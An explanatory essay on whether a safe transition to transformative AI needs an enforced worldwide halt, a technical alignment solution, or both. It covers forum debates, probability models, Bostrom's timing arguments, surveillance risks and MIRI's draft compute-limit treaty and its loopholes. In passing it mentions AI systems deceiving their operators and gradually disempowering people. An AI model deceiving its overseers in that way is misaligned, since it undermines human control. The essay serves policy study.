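# Whether a safe transition to transformative AI needs competent governance, a technical alignment solution, or both

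## The question and where it came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study its dangers disagree about what humanity would have to get right for it to arrive safely. One candidate is a technical method for building very capable machines that reliably do what their makers intend. The other is competent governance, meaning states and institutions that can agree on a policy for AI, impose it on everyone and keep it up, even if the policy is to leave the most dangerous systems unbuilt. Some people think either would be enough, some think only one of the two really matters, and others think humanity needs both.

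### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes the effects AI has. Many narrower systems together might transform an economy without any of them being an AGI, and an AGI that its owners never switched on would not be transformative.

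When the dispute began, transformative AI seemed remote to most people. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. AI that helps produce better AI shortens the time left to solve either the governance problem or the alignment problem.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what some stated person or group wants, and definitions differ on who that is. Paul Christiano's *Funding for alignment research* (2017) defined AI alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests", so a machine that faithfully served a dictator would be badly misaligned. Much technical work has the narrower goal of making a system do what its builder or operator wants, which the dictator's machine would meet. The claim that alignment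 is enough for a good future is nearly true by definition in Christiano's sense, but in the narrower sense it is a contestable claim about the world, because it depends on who the builders are and what everyone else does. People who argue about whether alignment is enough usually have the narrower sense in mind. They imagine a complete technical solution, meaning a method by which builders can reliably give a superintelligence exactly the aims they choose and have it keep them.

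Governance competence is the ability of states and institutions to choose a policy for AI, enforce it on everyone, and maintain it over time. Governance fails if any of these three steps fails. For example, a government may choose a good policy but be unable to enforce it on laboratories abroad, or a treaty may bind every country for ten years and then lapse. In this debate, "coordination" usually means a halt, which is an enforced worldwide stop to building AGI or superintelligence and the most demanding use of governance competence. A halt may be indefinite or last until the world meets a stated condition.

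### The exchange of October 2023

Much of the informal argument about AI risk takes place on the discussion forum LessWrong, and in October 2023 a lot of it was about whether to pause AI development. *AI Development Pause*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists several from a single fortnight: a defence of "responsible scaling policies" as "pauses done right", a notice of a street protest, a guest essay predicting that a pause would backfire, and, on 26 October, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Roko. Responsible scaling policies are commitments by AI companies to hold back more capable models until they have safeguards to match. Christiano had suggested that a very good policy of this kind, implemented well, might cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold.

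Roko did not believe it. Such a policy might reduce technical dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators, but he expected even machines that people could control to crowd humans out, much as an invasive species does. To survive, he thought, humanity had to solve the technical problems of alignment, which he suspected were less bad than the forum's regulars supposed. It also had to "land the plane", by which he meant bringing superintelligent AI to a stable equilibrium with humans still the primary beneficiaries of civilisation. An arrangement is a stable equilibrium if it recovers after shocks and no one able to change it would gain by doing so. The primary beneficiaries of an economy are those whose interests it and its institutions mainly serve, whether or not they run them. Until somebody had a plan for reaching that equilibrium, Roko wanted governments to stop AI development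 by collecting and destroying the hardware and dismantling the supply chain that makes advanced chips.

One commenter asked whether humanity needed both, and thought that either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly suffice. The commenter reasoned that a world able to coordinate that well could decline to build AGI, and that researchers who had a complete technical solution would probably aim it at something decent. Under questioning, the commenter narrowed the claim: sufficiently complete success on one side would give a relatively high chance of a relatively good outcome, compared with the situation in 2023. The commenter also said that both imagined worlds were probably "weird hypotheticals", that humanity was on course to solve neither problem, and that the sensible strategy was to work on both as hard as possible.

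A third participant agreed that the point would hold if either alignment or governance succeeded perfectly, but denied that this was any guide to action. The participant expected neither to come close to perfect, and so argued that humanity needed to succeed at both. After learning that the first commenter also wanted to pursue both, the third participant conceded that they disagreed less than it had seemed.

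They had been answering different questions. The first was talking about what complete success would achieve, and the third about the partial success that people are likely to get. Both can be right, because either competent governance or a technical alignment solution could be enough if fully achieved, even if partial success at both is not.

Roko soon added a note to the essay saying that he had significantly changed his mind and would explain in the coming weeks. In the current title, he calls for an end to developing AI "carelessly", but the essay's web address lacks that word, which suggests that he softened the title after publication. The essay is good evidence of how the question took shape, but not of Roko's later views.

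### An older version of the same argument

The question had already come up around 2017 or 2018, in the comments under a forum announcement of Christiano's grants. Research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable as well, and one commenter wondered whether that was a reason to hold back. David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who then posted as "capybaralet", thought not, because so many more people were working on capabilities that most safety research would add little by comparison. He also said that better social institutions seemed more important at that moment than technical work. Another participant advised anyone who could contribute equally to both to put technical work first. Krueger asked for the arguments behind that advice and said he considered strong global coordination "necessary and sufficient" and technical safety "plausibly neither".

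Asked to explain, Krueger said that coordination was necessary because a technical solution might not be enough. Existing institutions, he said, had not developed with superintelligent actors in mind, and new ones might come too late. He considered coordination sufficient because a world that coordinated strongly enough could refuse to build AGI. He admitted that this was a long shot, but he valued it as a fallback while researchers worked on the technical problem until they were satisfied with a solution, if one existed.

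His opponent in the thread held nearly the reverse, that solving the technical problem was clearly necessary, while strong coordination before AGI was helpful but dispensable. The opponent relied on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for technical work on alignment. Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew how to make a "nice" AI, so it made no difference whether the builders had good intentions or which of them won an arms race. The opponent thought it fairly plausible that a leading company would build a sufficiently aligned AGI and save the world with it, and far less plausible that the leaders of the day would bring in a permanent and otherwise utopian world government without AGI.

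Part of this quarrel was about how researchers should spend their time, which is a separate matter. The opponent agreed that progress on either problem makes the other easier and that both deserved effort, but guessed that cutting existential risk by five per cent would be much harder through coordination than through technical work. That is an estimate of what the next year of effort would achieve. Someone could accept it and still believe that a halt, if the world ever got one, would be enough.

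Since then, MIRI's side has changed more than the other. In 2023 MIRI adopted a new strategy, and one of its objectives is to make an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI more likely. MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity understands such systems far better, has justified confidence in that understanding, and can keep them out of malicious or incautious hands. The halt would not remove the need to solve the technical problem, so MIRI's support for it does not mean that MIRI has adopted Krueger's view.

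Krueger still has doubts about alignment. His forum profile lists a January 2025 post on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. In *All of David Scott Krueger (formerly: capybaralet)'s Comments + Replies*, he rejects the idea that alignment solves this problem. He also says the phrase "alignment is solved" is unclear, and takes it to mean that anyone can trivially make an AI system try to do what its user intends.

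### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

In this debate, claims that something is sufficient or necessary are about probability. Success in governance or alignment is sufficient if it makes a good outcome highly probable without success in the other. It is necessary if a good outcome is very improbable without it, even when the other succeeds. Nobody in the debate claims that either success would guarantee a good outcome, as a sufficient condition in logic would, since a world that had banned AGI for good could still destroy itself in a nuclear war.

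A little notation shows how the two ideas fit together. Let G be a good outcome, C governance competent enough to impose a halt and keep it, and T a complete technical solution. Two probabilities then carry the whole argument:

- P(G | C, not T), the chance of a good outcome if the halt holds and nobody ever solves alignment;
- P(G | T, not C), the chance if builders have the technical solution and governance is poor.

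Coordination is sufficient if the chance of a safe transition is high with coordination but without alignment. Alignment is necessary if that same chance is very low. So alignment is not necessary if coordination is sufficient, and by the same reasoning, coordination is not necessary if alignment is sufficient.

Both numbers may also lie in the middle. If a halt without alignment gave a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome, coordination would not be sufficient and alignment would not be necessary. Krueger's opponent challenged him on this point. Krueger had argued that a technical solution might not be enough, which shows only that the chance of a good outcome with alignment but without coordination may not be high. To establish that coordination is necessary, he needed to show that this chance is very low.

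People also call something necessary in a looser sense, when they simply do not expect the alternative to happen. The chance of a good outcome without a technical solution, averaged over the possible fates of the halt, is

P(G | not T) = P(C | not T) × P(G | C, not T) + P(not C | not T) × P(G | not C, not T).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent with a lasting halt and 5 per cent with neither a halt nor an alignment solution. If the chance of getting a halt is 2 per cent, the chance of a good outcome without solving alignment is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7 per cent. Alignment then looks indispensable, even though a halt would have been enough. If the chance of getting a halt is 50 per cent, the figure rises to about 48 per cent, with the same assumption about what a halt would do. Much of the older dispute was similarly about whether coordination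 would happen. Krueger's opponent called it insufficient mainly because they thought the world would never manage it, which is a forecast about C and not much evidence about what would follow from C.

The answer also depends on what counts as a good outcome. A permanent halt has a fair chance of securing survival, but it fails by definition if a good outcome must include the benefits that only superintelligence could bring. Krueger's opponent raised the possibility that never building AGI would forfeit enough value to be an existential catastrophe itself, and Krueger more or less agreed. Roko's standard, that humans be the primary beneficiaries of civilisation, is stricter than survival, but a world without AGI could in principle meet it.

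Coordination and alignment research can also succeed one after the other, as when a halt lasts until researchers have solved alignment. Krueger's fallback and MIRI's proposal both take this form. A good outcome from such a halt would not show that coordination alone suffices.

### Four positions

Nearly everyone in these exchanges assumed that things would probably go well if both governance and alignment succeeded, and badly if both failed. They disagreed about cases where only one succeeded, and their answers can be sorted by two yes-or-no questions.

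| Position | Is a halt enough without a technical solution? | Is a technical solution enough without competent governance? | The claim in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | Yes | Yes | Complete success on one side would make a good outcome highly probable, whatever happened on the other. |
| Only coordination is needed | Yes | No | A lasting halt would bring humanity through, while machines that obey their builders would not save a badly governed world. |
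| Only alignment is needed | No | Yes | Builders who could give a superintelligence exactly the aims they chose would bring humanity through, while a halt would break down or cost too much. |
| Both are needed | No | No | A halt alone would fail, and so would obedient machines alone. |

The 2023 reply to Roko belongs in the first row and Roko's essay in the last. Krueger's early comments go in the second row and his opponent's in the third, though the opponent says "no" to a halt largely because of a forecast that nobody will achieve one. The third participant in the 2023 discussion fits no single row, because that person accepted the first row's position for perfect successes and something close to the last row's for the successes humanity is likely to get. The table leaves out people who expect AI to turn out well without special effort, or badly whatever anyone does, because they reject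 the shared assumptions.

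## Why never building AGI might be enough, and why it might not

A halt would be a hard test of all three parts of governance competence. Governments would have to agree that AGI is too dangerous to build before somebody builds it. They would have to enforce the ban on every company, army and secret programme, including those in countries that never agreed to it. And they would have to keep enforcing it through wars, recessions and changes of government, long after the people who first feared AGI had died. If governments had an even chance of agreeing, an even chance of enforcing what they agreed and an even chance of keeping that up, the chance of a lasting halt would be one in eight.

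Enforcing a halt to AGI development takes different skills from regulating AI that companies are already building. Regulators test products, license firms and fine offenders, and they do well if they catch most of the dangerous cases, whereas a single undetected project could defeat a halt. But a halt requires less technical knowledge. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that a rule allowing AGI once its developers had met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that it could be hard to write the criteria precisely enough. Inspectors applying such a rule would have to recognise a safe AGI, which requires some of the knowledge that supporters of a halt hope to do without, while inspectors enforcing a ban would only have to recognise an attempt to build AGI.

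### The argument in steps

The commenter who answered Roko in 2023 argued roughly as follows:

1. A world with competent enough governance could stop everyone from building AGI indefinitely, and so avoid its dangers.
2. A world able to solve a coordination problem that large could probably also solve many smaller ones, including other threats to human survival.
3. Good policy and progress in other technologies would then make people much richer and happier.

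If all three are true, humanity has a relatively high chance of a relatively good future without ever learning to align a superintelligence.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since machines that nobody builds cannot harm anyone. But narrower AI systems would remain in use. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could do harm includes longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI and to other dangers that more advanced AI might have helped people manage. If development halted, people would have to manage all these dangers without that help, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

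### Whether skill at one ban carries over

A world that had stopped AGI would end up with trained inspectors, working relations between rival states and some practice in giving up a profitable technology. Its success would also be evidence of general competence, so it could probably solve easier coordination problems. But coordination problems differ in kind as well as in difficulty, so success at stopping AGI might not carry over to others.

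Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", as quoted in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and a great many actors have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

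The remedy depends on who can do the damage. If anyone with a modest laboratory could make a pathogen that kills billions, states would need police who caught nearly every culprit before they acted. If great powers each stood to gain by striking first, better policing at home would hardly help, and the world would need an authority over states. For now, stopping AGI mostly means restraining states and large companies, because few others can afford the data centres. A world that managed this might still be unable to stop a lone biologist from releasing a pathogen.

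Bostrom also points out that being able to prevent devastation need not mean being able to make states cooperate on anything else. In theory, one superpower could prevent devastation by dominating the other states. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but they kept building them. The second premise is therefore plausible if a halt grows out of broad cooperation, but weak if it comes from a sudden scare or a single country's dominance.

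### What a world without AGI would lose

People have grown much richer over the past two centuries without AGI, and a halt need not stop medicine, clean energy or narrower AI, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The third premise is therefore believable if "richer and happier" means that this trend continues. Bostrom thinks this standard is too low. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the magazine *UnHerd*, he said it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI, because all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He thought people should worry about AI somewhat more than they did, but had begun to fear that they would go too far and ban it permanently.

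Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any event that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if no one dies. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that potential by assuming that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support about 10^10 people. A civilisation that settled the supercluster could then sustain 10^23 people at once, and each second of delay in settling it would forfeit more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

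Bostrom concluded from those numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up a tiny share of the available time, while extinction forfeits all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* separates the loss from delayed expansion from the loss from failed expansion. On this way of counting, a halt that ends after a few centuries causes only a negligible loss from delay, but a permanent halt may cause the loss from failed expansion.

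The 2003 argument counts against never building AGI only if people cannot settle space without it. The argument does not establish that, because it concerns technology in general. A civilisation that never built AGI might still settle space slowly. More speculatively, it might one day meet aliens who had built superintelligence and could take whatever they wanted.

Others reject the standard itself. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* objects that the usual definition of existential risk assumes a particular ideal, in which "posthumans" colonise the universe and run simulations full of happy digital people. Someone who does not share that ideal has little reason to call a long and comfortable human future a catastrophe.

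A different complaint against a halt concerns people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of existing people and leaves out those who might never be born. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have 1,400 with it, which is roughly what they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, a launch raises average life expectancy when

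(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, then by the same reasoning the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Launching now or never are not the only choices. Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

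t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best wait falls to about four years. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, waiting costs more lives than it saves and the answer is to launch at once. The model favours never launching only when the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

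The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper for leaving out future generations and for replacing people's actual preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants informed consent. He admits that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. A permanent halt raises a consent problem too, since it would bind the dying and the very poor, who have the most to gain from gambling on AGI.

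A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the person-affecting view need not be correct, but could be one of several views in a "moral parliament". That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it also means that the 97 per cent figure cannot settle policy. The figure is about averages, since Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people like one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody.

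The loss from never building AGI also looks smaller to anyone who doubts the benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to think that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close. AI has advanced a lot since then, which weakens its point about timing, but anyone who expects less than a cure for ageing should still use a threshold well below 97 per cent. Medicine might also improve without AGI. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. He does not expect narrower AI to bring such gains quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

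How much the length of a halt matters depends on which people we count. If we count all possible future people, a thousand-year halt loses almost none of the future's value, while a permanent one may lose nearly all of it. If we count only people now alive, most of the loss comes early, because about 71 per cent of them would die within 50 years at the death rate in Bostrom's model. For them, a permanent halt is not much worse than a temporary one that lasts longer than that.

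### Surveillance and tyranny

The amount of surveillance states need to enforce a halt depends on what it takes to build AGI. As long as a project needs a huge data centre full of advanced chips, inspectors can monitor data centres and chip factories and mostly leave ordinary people alone. But hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. Bostrom describes a more extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for a global ban that would cover research into better algorithms as well as the computers. That would slow progress toward AGI that people could build at home, but states would have to police what people study and publish.

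Bostrom sketched an extreme form of such policing when he set out the vulnerable world hypothesis. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total. He was thinking of technologies that would let one person destroy a city, and AGI on a home computer might be one of them.

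Bostrom did not say whether the protection would be worth the danger. Surveillance on that scale could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone. A world government could fail everywhere at once, because no country outside it could show a better way to live. In the interview with Read, he added that AI could work out each citizen's political opinions and tailor propaganda to them, which might let a powerful enough regime make itself immune to overthrow. The narrower AI that a halt would leave legal could probably do much of this. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

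Governments cannot avoid this danger simply by enforcing less. Bostrom warns that if one state imposes a moratorium but exempts its armed forces, it pushes AI into military hands and raises the risk of a coup. A loose international agreement leaves the work to covert programmes and the least cooperative states. A strict agreement avoids both problems, but it gives the enforcers more power and leaves nowhere for development to continue if the ban outlives its purpose.

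In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world ever more vulnerable and stresses the downsides of relying too much on governance. If he is right, the other dangers that might justify a global enforcement system are smaller, and the case for one rests largely on the danger from AGI.

The risk of tyranny limits how likely a halt is to turn out well. If a lasting halt had a 20 per cent chance of hardening into permanent tyranny, the chance of a good outcome could not exceed 80 per cent, however well the halt prevented AGI. The halts most likely to last are also more likely to be tyrannical, because a government that citizens cannot remove is best placed to keep a ban in force for centuries. The risk seems modest while AGI still needs large, visible facilities, but it becomes serious if enforcement has to reach into homes.

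### Halts with an end and halts without one

Most people who call for a pause want it to be temporary. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding says the main motive is to give safety work time to catch up, because it is far from what humanity needs to stay in control. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition.

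An indefinite halt to AGI development and a conditional halt, which lasts until researchers solve alignment, might look the same for decades, with the same treaties and inspectors. A good outcome under an indefinite halt is that people live well without AGI, so they never need a technical solution. A conditional halt ends with people building AGI, which is safe only if the solution works. Someone who supports only a conditional halt is therefore relying on both governance and alignment.

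Whether a halt is enough also depends on the condition for ending it. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create, whether or not the machines went out of control. If he is right, "until alignment is solved" is too weak a condition. MIRI's condition partly addresses his concern because it also requires that people be able to keep such systems from malicious or incautious users.

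Researchers may also learn little during a halt that begins too early. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use its abilities to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, typically for months or a few years. But relying on such a late pause is dangerous, because anyone willing to break it would need little more work to finish an AGI, and the temptation to do so would be greatest then.

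A conditional halt has an advantage over a race to solve alignment in time: if alignment proves impossible, it leaves open Krueger's fallback of never building AGI. However, researchers might fail for decades without ever proving that alignment is impossible, while each new generation of politicians hears that a solution is close. Some countries might also accept the halt only because they expect it to end, and would have less reason to stay in it once that hope faded.

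A society could also make the mistake of postponing AGI for too long. Bostrom compares such a society to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water each time. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they always have time to wait a few more decades, and their successors will be in the same position. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing.

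### How long a halt could last

Suppose a halt has the same chance h of collapsing each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it survives n years is (1 − h)^n. Its chance of surviving a century is therefore about 37 per cent (0.99^100) if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and about 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
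|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

If a halt on AGI has the same risk of collapsing every year, however small, its chance of lasting forever is zero. It can last indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1 per cent and shrank by a twentieth each year, as people came to take the ban for granted, the halt would have about an 82 per cent chance of never collapsing. If the risk started at only 0.1 per cent but grew by 3 per cent a year, as computing got cheaper, the halt would have about a 54 per cent chance of lasting a century, compared with 90 per cent if the risk stayed constant.

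A halt could become easier or harder to maintain over time. Taboos can strengthen with age, and institutions get better with practice, but the benefits that a halt withholds also give people a motive to break it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. An ageing ruler with a secret laboratory would be one example of such an actor. Bostrom told Read he had begun to worry that people might decide to wait a thousand years before developing AI, and that civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for that long.

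The collapse of a ban on AGI would not necessarily be disastrous, because much depends on what people have learned by then. But it could also leave the world worse off than if there had been no ban. Bostrom notes that if chips and algorithms had improved throughout the ban, developers could make explosive advances as soon as it ended, in a world with no experience of living with weaker systems.

A conditional halt is less demanding, since it only has to last until researchers find a technical solution. If their yearly chance of finding one is a and the halt's yearly risk of collapse is h, the chance that they find it before the halt collapses is about a/(a + h). That chance is two in three if a is 2 per cent and h is 1 per cent, and about 95 per cent if h falls to 0.1 per cent. If alignment is ten times harder, so that a is 0.2 per cent, the chance with h at 1 per cent is only about one in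 six. If alignment is impossible, a is zero and humanity is left with Krueger's fallback, which can last indefinitely only if the yearly risk of collapse keeps falling toward zero.

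## Whether a halt could be agreed, checked and kept

How long a halt lasts depends a good deal on what its members have promised and how well they can check on one another. Most people who call for a halt leave those details for later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, sets them out in a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on older treaties that contain similar clauses.

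Scher and colleagues aim to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which they define for legal purposes as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, they set their limits below the scale of the leading models of 2025. They want the limits in force before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

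### The draft treaty

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block any decision. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The United States and China would be in charge because they do most of the world's frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, partly under pressure from the two powers and partly because members could keep buying AI chips. Taiwan, which makes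 most of those chips, is a difficult case because China claims it as its own territory. But Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The central rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

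| Computation used | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, though the technical body may exempt safe uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

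DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited training it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The treaty would let people keep using those models but not substantially retrain them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

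Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. At the speed assumed in the paper, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster just under the threshold would be of little use for a banned run.

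New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine the process requires, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory these chips use. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre.

They would then have to make sure that owners used the chips only for permitted training and for running finished models, which would stay legal. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let owners run models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure a site's power use, or repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If none of this satisfied the inspectors, the owner would have to switch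 the chips off.

The draft would also have governments ban or supervise research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials from the two leading countries could interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics, track where they found new jobs, and place auditors in sensitive organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

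For everything else, the treaty relies on intelligence agencies, informants and surprise visits. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

Members would not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside the agreement. If one of those states tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave after a year's notice, but only by giving up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would face the same threat of force afterwards.

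The treaty has no end date but is intended as a conditional halt. The proposal is to lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work, once strong controls on misuse exist, and once a single project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed with care. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

### Where the checks are weakest

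Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also admit that the United States would lose its lead, foreign inspectors would be exposed to commercial and military secrets, and governments would gain some tools for repression. They propose starting with less demanding measures to build confidence, with the full treaty to follow as leaders become more alarmed.

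Even with willing governments, small clusters are hard to find. Intelligence agencies can easily locate a site with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000. The authors are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, a range that includes their own limit of 16. A state that wanted to cheat could hide many small clusters and try to make them work together, which is one reason for the ban on research into distributed training.

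Under the inspection clause, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore rely on its own spies and satellites to watch the other. The draft allows for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns, but their intelligence agencies would still have to detect a secret project without being able to insist on an inspection.

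A country could also break the treaty quickly, because the treaty lets it keep its existing chips. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, and the treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that if members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to intervene. They chose to keep the chips because people benefit from existing AI, and because they think inspectors stationed at the data centres would notice a forbidden run.

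### How better algorithms erode a limit

A limit on computation loses force as algorithms improve, because developers get more capable models from the same amount of arithmetic. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then a training run at a fixed limit L is worth, after t years,

L × g^t

operations by the standards of the year in which the limit began.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a fixed limit allows 27 times as much effective training after three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year, which would allow 216 times as much over the same period.

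The technical body would have to cut its limit from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 within three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach at the sixfold rate. That is below the draft's threshold for monitoring training. By then, the undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, which would have needed two years for a banned run when the treaty began, could produce an equally capable model in less than four days.

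Recent models suggest that this is a practical concern. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of those models. The draft's limit is at least a hundred times stricter, but if algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold each year, developers would make up a factor of a hundred in about two and a half years. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high, so outsiders without access to a developer's records may misjudge how much it has used.

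The sixfold rate comes from a world in which thousands of researchers work freely with more chips every year. A halt would slow them even without a ban on research, because inspectors would be watching most of the computation, which Kaplan also calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But slower gains still add up, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research itself. If their restrictions cut the yearly gain to 20 per cent, a limit would weaken about as much in ten years as it does in one year at the sixfold rate.

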